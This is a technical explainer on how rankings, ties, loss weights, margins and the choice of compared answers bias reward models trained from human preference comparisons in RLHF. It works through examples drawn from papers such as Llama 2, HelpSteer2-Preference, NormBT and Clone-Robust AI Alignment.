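*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) analyzes InstructGPT's procedure. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, as it would be if training changed only the last layer of the reward model. It proves that the estimated reward converges on the true reward whether rankings are split into pairs or fitted with the full Plackett–Luce likelihood. The full likelihood gives less random error in large samples because it accounts for how comparisons from the same ranking depend on each other.

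A simulation compared the two methods using three random features per answer, rankings of four or nine answers, and between 10 and 500 samples. Both methods became more accurate with more samples. The full likelihood had the smaller error, and its advantage was larger with nine answers than with four.

For answers of nearly equal quality, standard variance formulas imply that splitting rankings into pairs, rather than using the full likelihood, raises the variance of the estimated rewards by 6 percent for rankings of four and by 14 percent for rankings of nine. A team that splits nine-answer rankings thus needs about 14 percent more of them for the same precision. The increase in variance never exceeds a third, however long the ranking. The full likelihood isn't much harder to compute, since it uses the same nine scores. Lambert notes that the developers of Starling, an early family of open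 chatbots, used it for their reward models.

In their convergence proofs, Zhu and colleagues measure error along the differences between answers that appear in the data, so the estimated reward of a rarely compared answer can remain far off. They construct a case with four possible answers in which always choosing the one with the highest estimated reward loses at least 0.1 in expected true reward, however many samples there are. Choosing by a cautious estimate, which lowers the rewards of answers with little data, avoids the problem. They see a similar benefit in InstructGPT's penalty for moving too far from the original language model.

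### Keeping only some of the pairs

Developers don't have to use every comparison in a ranking. They might keep only the comparisons between neighbouring ranks, because close comparisons seem the most informative, or only the one between the best and worst answers, because it has the clearest contrast. Either choice can bias the reward even if every annotator ranks honestly and the Plackett–Luce model holds exactly.

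Take three answers, A, B and C, with strengths 4, 2 and 1. In 105 rankings, the expected numbers are:

| Ranking, best first | Expected number |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 40 |
| A, C, B | 20 |
| B, A, C | 24 |
| B, C, A | 6 |
| C, A, B | 10 |
| C, B, A | 5 |

A ranks above B in 70 of the 105 rankings, or 66.7 percent, as expected when A has twice B's strength. A and B are adjacent in 79 rankings, and A ranks above B in 50 of those, or 63.3 percent. In the other 26, they take first and last place, and A is first in 20, or 76.9 percent.

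The distortion arises because A, the stronger answer, usually ranks directly below B when it loses to B. B's wins over A are therefore especially likely to appear among neighbouring pairs. They rarely appear among best-against-worst pairs, because A seldom finishes last. As a result, neighbouring pairs make the answers look too similar, while best-against-worst pairs make them look too different.

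Fitting the pairwise loss to each selection, with unlimited data, gives the following reward gaps:

| Comparisons kept | A's share against B | Gap between A and B | Gap between B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 66.7% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Best against each of the others | 66.7% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Neighbouring ranks | 63.3% | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Each of the others against worst | 73.2% | 1.00 | 0.76 |
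| Best against worst | 76.9% | 1.20 | 0.88 |

Keeping the winner's comparisons with every other answer causes no bias, but keeping the loser's comparisons does. The Plackett–Luce model builds a ranking from the top, picking one of the remaining answers at each step, and the odds of picking A over B are 2 to 1 whenever both remain. Comparing the picked answer with all those that remain preserves these odds. The model has no equivalent rule for building a ranking from the bottom, so comparing the loser with every other answer doesn't preserve them.

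Researchers call the conversion of rankings into comparisons "rank breaking". In *Generalized Method-of-Moments for Rank Aggregation*, Azari Soufiani, Chen and colleagues worked out when it goes wrong. For any two answers, the odds that one beats the other among the comparisons kept must equal the ratio of the answers' strengths. Such methods as using all pairs, comparing the answer at one rank with every answer below it, and using only the order of the bottom few answers meet this condition. Comparing only neighbouring ranks fails unless all the answers are equally strong. Comparing only the best answer with the worst fails in the example above, because the odds are 20 to 6 instead of 2 to 1.

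Azari Soufiani and colleagues proved this for an estimator that solves a set of equations instead of minimising the pairwise loss. Zhao and Xia (2018), in *Composite Marginal Likelihood Methods for Random Utility Models*, extended the theory to the pairwise loss. For the Plackett–Luce model, they too recommended combining sets of comparisons, where each set compares one rank with all lower ranks. Different sets can have different weights, but all comparisons within a set must have the same weight. Khetan and Oh's weights follow this rule, as does weighting every pair equally.

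The experiments agree with the theory where its assumptions hold. In simulations by Azari Soufiani and colleagues with up to 1,000 rankings, estimates from neighbouring pairs were less accurate than estimates from all pairs. They were also worse on real rankings of ten kinds of sushi by 5,000 people. But on the sushi data, even the estimates from all pairs didn't converge to those from the full likelihood, probably because the Plackett–Luce model fits those rankings poorly. When the model is wrong, different ways of using the same rankings can lead to different rewards, none of which is simply the true one.

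### Training on the best and worst answers

Developers who generate several answers to a prompt often train on just the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. This gives one pair per prompt, so it avoids both the repeated updates and the need for a divisor. The labels also look cleaner, but only because the selection discards most of the comparisons that the weaker answer wins, and the labeller is no more reliable than before. In the example, the weaker of A and B wins a third of all their comparisons but only 23 percent of those where one is ranked best and the other worst.

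The distortion grows with the number of answers. For answers of nearly equal quality, the Plackett–Luce formula implies that best-against-worst pairs multiply every reward gap by

$$1+\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{3}+\dots+\frac{1}{K-1}.$$

Neighbouring pairs multiply it by the same sum divided by $K-1$:

| Answers ranked | Best against worst | Neighbouring ranks |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.50 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 1.83 | 0.61 |
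| 9 | 2.72 | 0.34 |

Multiplying all the gaps by the same factor keeps the answers in the same order but still changes the chatbot's further training, which balances the reward against a penalty for moving away from the original model. Multiplying every gap by 2.72 has the same effect as dividing that penalty by 2.72, so training pushes the chatbot harder towards whatever the reward favours, including any label bias. A developer who notices this can raise the penalty to compensate.

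Uneven stretching is harder to undo. In the example with strengths 4, 2 and 1, the gap between A and B grows by 74 percent and the gap between B and C by only 26 percent. If $K$ varies, gaps on nine-answer prompts also grow about one and a half times as much as gaps on four-answer prompts. A reward model that can't tell those prompts apart will overweight whatever makes answers good on the nine-answer ones. Dividing by the number of comparisons can't correct this, because every prompt supplies exactly one comparison.

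Middling answers also drop out of the data. In a simulation by Khetan and Oh with a similar gap in coverage, each person saw 128 of 1,024 items and ranked only the bottom eight. About 200 of the strongest items were never compared, so the overall error barely fell as the sample grew, although the estimates for the 400 weakest items kept improving.

Pairing the best answer with one picked at random from the rest also gives one pair per prompt, and it causes no bias under the Plackett–Luce model. Developers can also use one set of scores to choose the best and worst answers, then ask a new annotator to compare them. Selection is harmful when the same label decides whether a pair stays in the data and trains the model. If the second judgment is independent of the first, upsets stay in the data at their natural rate.

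The same distinction applies to weights in general. Zhao and Xia's guarantee allows each pair of answers to have its own weight, provided the weight is the same whichever answer wins. Weights that depend on the outcome, such as those based on the annotator's preference strength, have no such general guarantee.

### Ties and other incomplete rankings

Khetan and Oh warn that weighting all pairs equally can give wrong answers even with unlimited data. This does not contradict the other results, because the warning is about incomplete rankings. Suppose someone puts A first, then B, C and D in no particular order, then E, then F. This ranking shows that B beats E but not whether B beats C. Using every comparison it implies breaks the rule that an answer compared with one lower-ranked answer must also be compared with all the other lower-ranked answers.

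In one simulation, people ranked 128 items, but only the items in eight randomly chosen places were known exactly. Khetan and Oh's method, which compares the items in those places only with the items ranked below them, became steadily more accurate as the data grew. Estimates from the same number of randomly chosen comparisons eventually stopped improving. But with few rankings, these estimates could be more accurate because they had less random error. A biased way of selecting comparisons can therefore look better in a small pilot study and worse at full scale.

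Ties could cause the same problem in InstructGPT, whose labelling screen encouraged them for answers of similar quality. Dropping ties does not bias the odds if they only become more common as answers get closer in strength, as in Davidson's model. But if a labeller picks out the worst of three answers and ties the other two, only the comparisons against the worst remain, and these give A a 73.2 percent share against B instead of 66.7 percent. A labeller who picks out the best and ties the rest causes no bias. The effect of dropping ties therefore depends on how labellers use them, which cannot be seen in a data set that stores only the remaining pairs.

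Ties may also change how much a prompt counts. The published formula divides by $K(K-1)/2$, the number of possible pairs. If InstructGPT's code did the same after dropping ties, a prompt with nine answers and 12 tied pairs would have had two-thirds the weight of a prompt with no ties. Dividing by the number of remaining pairs would restore its full weight.

### When the Plackett–Luce model is wrong

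The case for best-against-the-rest comparisons, and for Khetan and Oh's weights, depends on the kind of randomness the Plackett–Luce model assumes. Zhao and Xia show that the advice changes with the model. If each answer's perceived quality varies symmetrically around its true quality, as with the normal curve in Thurstone's law, they recommend using all pairs with equal weight.

Using all pairs is the safer default because it doesn't select comparisons by rank. Each pair of answers in a ranking supplies one comparison, so the observed shares are how often people put one answer above the other. The Bradley–Terry formula may still convert those shares into slightly wrong reward gaps, and near-duplicates in the list can still affect the fit.

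The choice of method may affect the answers' order less than the size of the gaps between them. On the 5,000 complete sushi rankings, Khetan and Oh measured how well each method's overall order matched individual people's rankings. The correlation was 0.309 for both the full likelihood and their weighted pairs, and 0.315 for a simple count based on average rank.

Equal weights also offer some protection against careless ranking. With nine answers, Khetan and Oh's weights make the comparison between the two worst answers count eight times as much as any comparison involving the winner. This is efficient if annotators order the worst answers as carefully as the best. But if annotators stop paying attention once they have found the good answers, the least reliable comparisons get the most weight.

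## When some comparisons count more than others

Developers often weight some comparisons more heavily in the loss, for example because the annotator felt strongly or several annotators agreed. It matters whether the weight would have been the same if the other answer had won, as a short calculation shows.

Suppose a share $p$ of judgments favour A over B, and every judgment of this pair has the same weight $w$. With a reward gap of $d$, the pair contributes

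$$-w\big[p\ln\sigma(d)+(1-p)\ln\sigma(-d)\big]$$

to the loss. Its slope is $w(\sigma(d)-p)$, which is zero where $\sigma(d)=p$, whatever the value of $w$. If the reward model can match every pair's win share at once, every pair's term is at its minimum, and changing the weights can't move the best fit as long as they stay positive. If the model can't match them all, the weights decide which pairs it fits well, as in the earlier example of prompts with nine and four answers.

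Now suppose judgments for A have an average weight of $w_A$ and judgments for B an average weight of $w_B$. The best fit becomes

$$d=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}+\ln\frac{w_A}{w_B}.$$

The last term shifts the gap even when the model is perfectly flexible and the data are unlimited.

### Counting strong preferences more

For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues introduced a scaled loss, which multiplies each comparison's term by its preference strength $m$:

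$$-m\ln\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big).$$

The strength is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". A "much better" label therefore has the same effect as three copies of a "slightly better" one.

Suppose 60 percent of annotators find A slightly better and 40 percent find B much better, and the loss gives slight preferences a weight of 1 and strong ones a weight of 3. A then gets a total weight of 0.6 and B gets 1.2, so the fitted reward model predicts that B wins two-thirds of the time. B's reward is 0.69 higher than A's, whereas without weights A's would be 0.41 higher.

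If the reward is meant to predict which answer an annotator will choose, this is an estimation bias, because 60 percent choose A. If it is meant to reflect how much the choice matters to people, the weighted result may be fairer. For any single pair, the scaled loss gives the higher reward to the answer with the larger total preference strength. It would also reverse the result in the earlier 70–30 pooling example if the minority marked their choices "much better" and the majority marked theirs "slightly better".

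That proviso matters a lot because the developer chooses the weights of 1 and 3. If a "much better" label counted 1.4 times as much as a "slightly better" one, A would keep its lead. The loss also gives triple weight to every comparison from an annotator who calls everything "much better". HelpSteer2-Preference's guidelines limit such differences between annotators by tying the grades to criteria. For example, annotators should choose "much better" if one answer is correct and the other isn't. But the same grade covers major differences in readability and formatting, so the weights can amplify a label bias towards polished answers as well as a concern for accuracy.

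The scaled loss distorts the reward even when all annotators have the same preferences. Suppose they perceive the true reward gap between answers A and B plus random noise, and say "slightly better" for a perceived gap below 1, "better" for 1 to 2 and "much better" above 2. If A wins 75 percent of the time, its wins also get stronger labels on average than B's, so the loss gives them more weight. With logistic noise, which makes the Bradley–Terry model hold exactly, the fitted reward is still higher for A, but the gap is 1.36 instead of 1.10.

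The 60–40 reversal can't happen within a single pair in HelpSteer2-Preference, because Wang and colleagues reduced each pair's labels to one before weighting. Given three votes of "A slightly better" and two of "B much better", their procedure keeps the three most similar labels, which are the votes for A, so A wins with a weight of 1. The reversal can still happen across pairs that the reward model can't tell apart. If detailed answers win slightly in 60 percent of such pairs and concise answers win by a lot in the other 40 percent, the model learns to favour concise ones.

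Wang and colleagues expect the scaled loss to be less sensitive to annotation errors, since annotators make more mistakes when the difference is slight. That is plausible, and the scaled loss also reduces the bias from forced choices. In the earlier example where annotators broke most ties in favour of length, longer answers won 59 percent of all comparisons. That share falls to 55 percent if the forced choices have a weight of 1 and the rest an average weight of 2. But the guidelines told annotators to pick the shorter of two otherwise equal answers and call it slightly better, so the scaled loss also weakens the effect of that rule.

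### Demanding a minimum gap

Meta's developers had already used preference strength in a different way. *Llama 2* (2023), the paper on Meta's second family of open language models, describes a margin loss:

$$-\ln\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)-m\big).$$

The preferred answer must now score $m$ higher than the other before the loss treats the two as tied. Annotators used four grades, from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better / unsure". The team tried margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for these grades, and also margins a third as large.

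A margin widens the gap even if every comparison has the same one. For a win share $p$ and a margin $m$, the loss is smallest where

$$p\,\sigma(m-d)=(1-p)\,\sigma(m+d).$$

With $p=0.75$ and $m=1$, writing $u$ for $e^d$ turns this into $u^2-2eu-3=0$. The positive solution is $u=5.94$, so the gap is 1.78 instead of 1.10. Other win shares give:

| A's win share | No margin | Margin of 1 | Margin of 3 |
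|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.73 | 2.32 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 1.78 | 3.70 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 3.10 | 5.08 |

The margin never changes the order of the answers, but it widens small reward gaps proportionally more than large ones. A margin of 3 makes the gap 2.3 times as large when 90 percent of annotators prefer one answer, and 5.7 times as large when 60 percent do. Two answers that divide annotators almost evenly can therefore end up with very different rewards.

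The Llama 2 team also found that their margins pushed rewards towards the extremes, splitting the scores into two clusters, and that larger margins did this more. They warned that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such a change. They standardised the scores before reinforcement learning, which undoes a uniform stretch but not an uneven one. The margins raised accuracy on held-out comparisons by about half a percentage point.

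Margins help a minority with strong preferences much less than scaling the loss does. In the 60–40 example, with a margin of 1 for "slightly better" and 3 for "much better", A still leads by 0.40, almost the same as without margins. When the two rewards are equal, a judgment with margin $m$ contributes a gradient of size $\sigma(m)$ on the gap, which is 0.5 with no margin and always stays below 1. The strongest preference therefore counts at most twice as much as the weakest, so a minority of less than a third can never give its preferred response the higher reward. Under the scaled loss, a minority of more than a quarter can do so if its preferences are strong and the majority's are slight.

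Wang and colleagues prefer the scaled loss for a different reason. They worry that the margin loss could push the model away from a correct prediction because it can stay high even when the model ranks the answers correctly. If annotators call an answer "much better" and the model already scores it 1 point higher, the margin loss is 2.13 and the scaled loss only 0.94. But training updates depend on the slope of the loss, not its value, and here both losses widen the score gap with slopes of similar size (0.88 and 0.81). The losses differ more when the model is badly wrong. If it scores the "much better" answer 3 points lower, the slope of the scaled loss is almost three times as steep.

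Meta later dropped the margin, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the reason as "diminishing improvements after data scaling". With more data, the reward model can probably learn most of a preference's strength from how consistently one kind of answer beats another. The team also filtered out pairs of similar responses, which would have removed many of the pairs that a margin treats differently from the rest. Lambert notes that most developers use only the direction of each preference, not its strength.

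### Softer targets and learned thresholds

Label smoothing changes the target instead of the weight. It treats every comparison as if the preferred answer had won with probability $1-\alpha$ and lost with probability $\alpha$:

$$-(1-\alpha)\ln\sigma(d)-\alpha\ln\sigma(-d),$$

where $d$ is the preferred answer's lead. A win share of $p$ then becomes $p(1-\alpha)+(1-p)\alpha$. With $\alpha=0.1$, 75 percent becomes 70 percent, the same effect as a wrong click one time in ten. No gap can then exceed ln 9, or 2.20, even if the annotators are unanimous.

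Smoothing can stop a reward model from becoming overconfident on limited data, but it doesn't correct for wrong clicks. Wrong clicks already shrink the gap between two responses, and smoothing shrinks it further, so a correction has to widen it. If a known share $\varepsilon$ of labels is flipped at random, an observed share of $s$ implies a true share of $(s-\varepsilon)/(1-2\varepsilon)$. With 10 percent of labels flipped, for example, an observed 70 percent implies a true 75 percent. Robust DPO builds this correction into its loss.

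Smoothing can also vary with preference strength. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) give an example in which the target falls from 95 percent for the strongest of four grades to 65 percent for the weakest. They criticise these soft labels, along with the margin and scaled losses, because none is derived from a model of how people choose a grade, so developers have to guess the numbers.

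Their alternative assumes that annotators perceive the reward gap with some noise and choose a grade according to which thresholds it passes. The chance that the perceived gap falls below a threshold $\zeta_k$ is

$$\sigma(\zeta_k-d),$$

and the chance of a particular grade is the difference between two such terms. Training learns the thresholds along with the rewards. If people really do choose grades this way, the fitted gap converges on the true one, without the inflation of the scaled loss. The thresholds need a penalty to keep them small, because multiplying all rewards and thresholds by the same factor would otherwise keep lowering the loss whenever the model has sorted every training pair into the right grade.

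The methods give quite different results for the 60–40 example:

| Method | Numbers used | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise loss | None | A leads by 0.41 |
| Margin loss | Margins of 1 and 3 | A leads by 0.40 |
| Soft labels | Targets of 75% and 95% | B leads by 0.12 |
| Scaled loss | Weights of 1 and 3 | B leads by 0.69 |
| Thresholds | Fixed at 0, ±1 and ±2 | B leads by 0.72 |

The threshold model assumes that all annotators perceive the same gap between A and B. Under that assumption, the many "much better" votes for B would be unlikely if A were ahead, so the model puts B ahead. But it also predicts plenty of milder votes for B, and the example has none. This suggests that the annotators want different things, which a single gap can't represent. The model also uses the same thresholds for all annotators, so it can correct for a general habit of exaggerating but not for some annotators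 being more emphatic than others.

Afsharrad and colleagues report that when their reward model misorders a pair, the average size of the mistake is 0.50, compared with 3.83 for a model trained with the ordinary pairwise loss. Part of this drop may only reflect a smaller reward scale, since the pairwise loss doesn't fix the scale of rewards and the penalty on thresholds keeps rewards small. The number of mistakes also fell, from 433 to 282, and that count doesn't depend on the reward scale.

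*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) replaces absolute grades with data on which of two preferences is stronger. If the preference for A over B is stronger than the preference for C over D, the current reward gap between C and D becomes the margin for A and B. Training treats that margin as a fixed number, because the model could otherwise lower its loss by reversing the order of C and D. This method removes the need to guess how large a margin "much better" should get, but the margin still widens reward gaps.

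Reward models can also overfit strong-preference pairs, and giving those pairs extra weight could make this worse. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024), which estimates preference strength from the data and uses it to set margins, found that training loss fell unusually fast on these pairs while held-out loss rose. Combining margins with soft labels worked particularly well for these pairs.

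### Weighting by agreement and confidence

Weighting comparisons by annotator agreement gives every vote on the same pair the same weight. If nine out of ten annotators prefer A to B, the nine votes for A and the one for B are weighted equally, so the best fit for a model flexible enough to match every pair is still a 90 percent preference for A. Real models can't match every pair exactly, so the weights affect which pairs they fit more closely.

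Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used an extreme form of this weighting, including some pairs and leaving out others. They trained four reward models, each on 2,000 comparisons of summaries. The pairs were those with the highest agreement, those with the lowest, a spread of agreement levels, or a random selection. The model trained on the spread was the most accurate on a random test set, and the one trained on low-agreement pairs was by far the least accurate.

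The choice of pairs also affected which qualities the rewards tracked. The high-agreement model's rewards had a rank correlation of 0.75 with experts' ratings of factual consistency and 0.35 with their ratings of coherence. For the model trained on pairs with a spread of agreement levels, the figures were 0.35 and 0.54. Gooding and Mansoor conclude that maximising agreement may leave a reward model only superficial distinctions to learn from. But factual consistency is hardly superficial. The model trained on random pairs also had a correlation of 0.69 with the consistency ratings, even though agreement on those pairs was mixed too. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because there were so few comparisons.

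Confidence weights have become popular for labels from AI annotators. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, trained a small language model on 30 percent of a data set's human comparisons and had it label the rest. If the small model gives the better-scoring answer a probability $q$ of winning, they label that answer as preferred and give the comparison a weight of $2q-1$. The weight rises from zero when $q = 1/2$ to one when $q = 1$.

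The weight depends only on the pair, but the labels no longer show how strongly an answer was favored. If $q$ is 75 percent, the same answer always wins the comparison, so the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. Using $q$ as a soft label would stop the gap at 1.10, the correct value. At the start of training, when the gap is zero, both methods have a gradient of size $q-0.5$. They differ later because the soft label's gradient falls to zero at the correct gap, while the gradient under confidence weighting shrinks but never reaches zero.

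Afzali and colleagues used these weights to train chatbots directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. They measured how often an independent reward model preferred the trained chatbot's answer to one from the same chatbot before this training. On average, this rate was about five percentage points higher with the weights than with either unweighted AI labels or human labels. Weighting also worked better than keeping only the most confident 30 percent of pairs, with an average rate of 72.3 percent compared with 68.5 percent. Each result comes from a single training run.

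The small models matched human labels on only 63 to 69 percent of the comparisons they hadn't seen, so their success as annotators is surprising. Weighting may help by removing noisy labels. But a model that has learned to favour length will be most confident when one answer is much longer, so confidence weights would amplify that bias. The independent reward model might not reveal this if it favours length too.

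### Weights that nobody chose

The ordinary pairwise loss gives every comparison the same weight, but some still change the model far more than others. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2026) traces this to how a reward model represents answers.

The final layer computes the reward as a weighted sum, $r=w\cdot h+b$, of the numbers $h$ in the model's internal representation of an answer. After a comparison, training changes the weights $w$ in proportion to the gradient of the loss, which has size

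$$\big(1-\sigma(d)\big)\,\lVert h_w-h_l\rVert.$$

The first factor is the prediction error, the probability that the model gave to the wrong outcome. The second is the distance between the representations of the preferred and rejected answers. If the model gives both answers the same reward, the error is 0.5. A pair at a distance of 10 then has a gradient of size 5, and a pair at a distance of 2 has a gradient of size 1, although the prediction error is the same for both.

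The effect on the rewards is even more uneven. The reward gap between the two answers is $w\cdot(h_w-h_l)$, so adding a multiple of $h_w-h_l$ to $w$ changes the gap in proportion to the square of the distance between $h_w$ and $h_l$. One plain gradient step on the final layer therefore moves the first pair's gap 25 times as far as the second's.

Comparisons affect the reward model least when the two responses differ by one decisive mistake. In one of Xie and colleagues' examples, two programs for finding a number's largest prime factor are identical except that the wrong one tests whether `n` is prime where it should test `j`. The two texts have nearly the same representation, so the comparison barely changes the model. A refusal and a compliant answer to a dangerous request look very different, so comparing them changes the model a lot.

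For the rest of the network, the argument is less exact. Xie and colleagues assume that answers with similar representations also respond similarly to changes in the network's parameters. Under this assumption, the size of the whole gradient is at most proportional to the distance. Close pairs must therefore have small gradients, but this doesn't prove that distant pairs have large ones.

Measurements support the link. Among pairs with almost the same prediction error, the gradient still grew with distance. The pattern also appeared in RewardBench, a test in which a reward model has to score the better of two answers higher. Of its four categories, reasoning, which covers mathematics and code, had the smallest distances and gradients. Across pairs, the correlation between distance and the sensitivity of the reward gap to the model's parameters was 0.93 for one model. For the other, it rose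 from 0.68 to 0.93 after some training.

Their correction, NormBT, multiplies each comparison's loss by

$$\frac{\mu}{\lVert h_w-h_l\rVert+\epsilon},$$

where $\mu$ is a running average of the distance in recent batches and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A pair at half the average distance gets a weight of about 2, and one at twice the average gets about a half. Training treats the weight as a constant. The distances come from calculations the model makes anyway, so the correction costs almost nothing.

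Xie and colleagues tested it on two small models, Google's Gemma with 2 billion parameters and Meta's Llama 3.2 with 3 billion. They trained each on 80,000 comparisons from Unified-Feedback, a mixture of public data sets, and separately on the 80,000 in Skywork. These are the accuracies on RewardBench:

| Model and data | All categories, standard loss | All categories, NormBT | Reasoning, standard loss | Reasoning, NormBT |
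|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, Unified-Feedback | 72.3% | 73.6% | 75.4% | 80.7% |
| Llama, Unified-Feedback | 75.2% | 77.0% | 71.7% | 76.9% |
| Gemma, Skywork | 78.6% | 80.1% | 77.5% | 80.7% |
| Llama, Skywork | 80.3% | 81.5% | 67.1% | 74.6% |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from reasoning, where the theory predicts it. Some other categories got slightly worse. For example, Llama trained on Skywork scored 2.2 points lower on ordinary chat. When the team repeated the comparison with five random seeds on 40,000 pairs, the average gain was 1.5 points (standard error 0.6) and the gain on reasoning was 5.2 points (standard error 2.1).

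For the one pair of models that the team checked on other tests, accuracy also rose, from 30.1 to 34.2 percent on RewardBench 2 and from 57.9 to 59.0 percent on RM-Bench. On RM-Bench's Hard pairs, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, it rose by 3.0 points, while on Easy pairs it fell by 0.8. This fits the idea that large, superficial differences had received too much weight. NormBT also picked better answers from sets of up to 402, as judged by a larger reward model.

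NormBT's weight doesn't depend on which answer won, so by the rule at the start of this section it leaves the ideal reward unchanged if the model can match every win share. The distance effect slows learning on close pairs but doesn't change the rewards that training would eventually reach, so it isn't strictly an estimation bias. In practice, training usually stops after one pass through the data, long before reaching those rewards, so close pairs remain poorly learned. A model that can't fit every pair will also balance its errors across pairs differently under NormBT.

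Two answers can be a small distance apart because they differ in a subtle but important way, or because they are equally good, in which case the label is little better than chance. NormBT gives extra weight to both kinds of pair. Xie and colleagues warn that it could amplify noise in data with many near-duplicates. Their own data exclude pairs with identical ratings, so a project that forces annotators to choose between equal answers would be a harder test.

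The correction also depends on the running average, without which Gemma's accuracy on Unified-Feedback fell to 67.8 percent, well below its accuracy with the standard loss. The listed training settings use plain gradient descent with momentum, but many developers use Adam, which rescales each parameter's steps. Distant pairs should still dominate a batch under Adam, because it works on the batch's combined gradient, but the size of NormBT's benefit could differ. Xie and colleagues didn't use their reward models for full reinforcement learning. The correction is also untested on much larger models, which may already separate a correct program from a subtly broken one.

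## How the choice of answers and annotators shifts the reward

How often each pair appears in the data already acts as a loss weight. Adding one answer to the set can also change which of the existing answers gets the highest reward, even if nobody changes their mind about any pair.

### Why the reward follows average wins

Suppose each answer to a prompt can have its own reward, and there are unlimited labels. Both answers in a comparison come at random from the same set, in which answer $z$ has frequency $q_z$. If $P(y\succ z)$ is the share of judgments that favour $y$ over $z$, the slope of the pairwise loss with respect to $y$'s reward is proportional to

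$$\sum_z q_z\big[\sigma(r_y-r_z)-P(y\succ z)\big].$$

At the minimum this is zero for every answer, so

$$\sum_z q_z\,\sigma(r_y-r_z)=\sum_z q_z\,P(y\succ z).$$

The right side is $y$'s Borda score, its average share of wins against answers from the set. The left side is the average share that the fitted rewards predict. This prediction is the same function of $r_y$ for every answer and rises with $r_y$, so an answer with a higher Borda score must also have a higher reward.

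The score is named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed a voting rule of this kind in the 18th century. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to Zermelo's 1929 paper, and Siththaranjan and colleagues applied the result to reward models. An answer's reward therefore depends on which other answers it is compared with and how often.

### A paraphrase that changes the winner

Suppose answer A explains a topic with an analogy and answer B explains it with a worked calculation. Annotators prefer A 55 percent of the time, so A's reward is 0.20 higher. The developer then adds C, a paraphrase of B with one clumsy sentence. When annotators compare A and C, their choice still depends on whether they prefer an analogy or a calculation, so they choose A 55 percent of the time. But when they compare B and C, the clumsy sentence is the only real difference, and they choose B 90 percent of the time.

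| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Total | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.10 | 0 |
| B | 0.45 | – | 0.90 | 1.35 | 0.36 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.10 | – | 0.55 | −0.80 |

B now has the highest reward, and the model predicts that B beats A 59 percent of the time, although annotators still prefer A. Further training on this reward would push the chatbot towards calculations because the data set happened to contain a bad calculation.

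The order of A and B reverses even though no label is biased. If people split over A and B because they want different kinds of explanation, the reversal comes from pooling their preferences, but the developer's choice of answers determines which of the two gets the higher reward. If C had been an exact copy of B, the order wouldn't have reversed, because B would have won only half of its comparisons with C. B overtakes A once it beats C more than 65 percent of the time. A would keep its lead if C made up less than an eighth of the answers in the comparisons.

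### When the choice of rivals makes no difference

The example works only because no single set of rewards fits all three win shares. If the Bradley–Terry model held, A's odds against C would equal its odds against B times B's odds against C, or 11 to 1. A would then beat C 92 percent of the time instead of 55. A's win shares would total 1.47 and B's 1.35, and A's reward would still be 0.20 higher than B's.

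If the reward model can fit every win share with one shared reward, the choice of answers affects only random error, as do loss weights that ignore which answer wins. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* adds that, in this case, a majority prefers the highest-reward answer to each other answer.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted rewards still rank answers by average utility even when annotators differ, if people's deviations from the average are independent between answers and follow the same well-behaved distribution, such as a normal distribution. Near-duplicate answers break the independence condition, because a person who likes B's approach more than most people do will also like C's more than most.

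### Robustness to near-duplicates

Language models produce many near-duplicates, since they often answer the same prompt in much the same way. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, define what it would take for a reward model to be unaffected by them. Let $r$ be the rewards before adding an answer $y'$ and $r'$ the rewards afterwards. For any tolerance $\delta$, however small, there must be a distance $\epsilon$ such that adding an answer within $\epsilon$ of an existing answer $y$ gives

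$$|r'(y)-r'(y')|\le\delta\quad\text{and}\quad|r'(z)-r(z)|\le\delta$$

for every existing answer $z$. The definition assumes enough labels to measure each win share exactly, because otherwise a new answer could legitimately change the rewards by adding information.

The standard fit fails this test even for exact copies. The counterexample has three answers, which the researchers turn into descriptions of Paris focused on romance, art or food in a later experiment. Of the annotators, 40 percent prefer romance to art to food, 30 percent prefer food to romance to art, and 30 percent prefer art to food to romance. Each person's first choice has a strength of 100, the second 10 and the third 1. Romance therefore beats art 64 percent of the time, art beats food 64 percent, and food beats romance 55 percent.

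| Answer | Total wins | Total wins after copying the food answer |
|---|---|---|
| Romance | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| Art | 1.00 | 1.64 |
| Food | 0.91 | 1.41 |

Copying the food answer helps art, which usually beats food, and hurts romance, which usually loses to it. Art moves into first place.

Procaccia and colleagues tested this with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, which wrote the descriptions and simulated the three kinds of annotator. One data set of 1,000 comparisons covered romance, art and food. A second added a fourth topic, restaurants, which overlaps with food. Reward models trained with the standard loss gave romance the highest average reward on the first data set and art the highest on the second, as the theory predicts.

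Their remedy weights each answer by how much of the space of possible answers it represents. An embedding model turns each text into a point, and an answer's weight is the share of the space that lies closer to it than to any other answer in the data. The loss then multiplies each comparison's term by the weights of both answers. For example, three answers at the corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1) of a square have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-duplicate of the third at (0.9, 1) cuts the third's weight to 0.025 and gives the duplicate 0.395. The first two keep 0.34 and 0.24, so their influence hardly changes.

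With these weights, the average rewards for the three Paris topics were about the same on both data sets.

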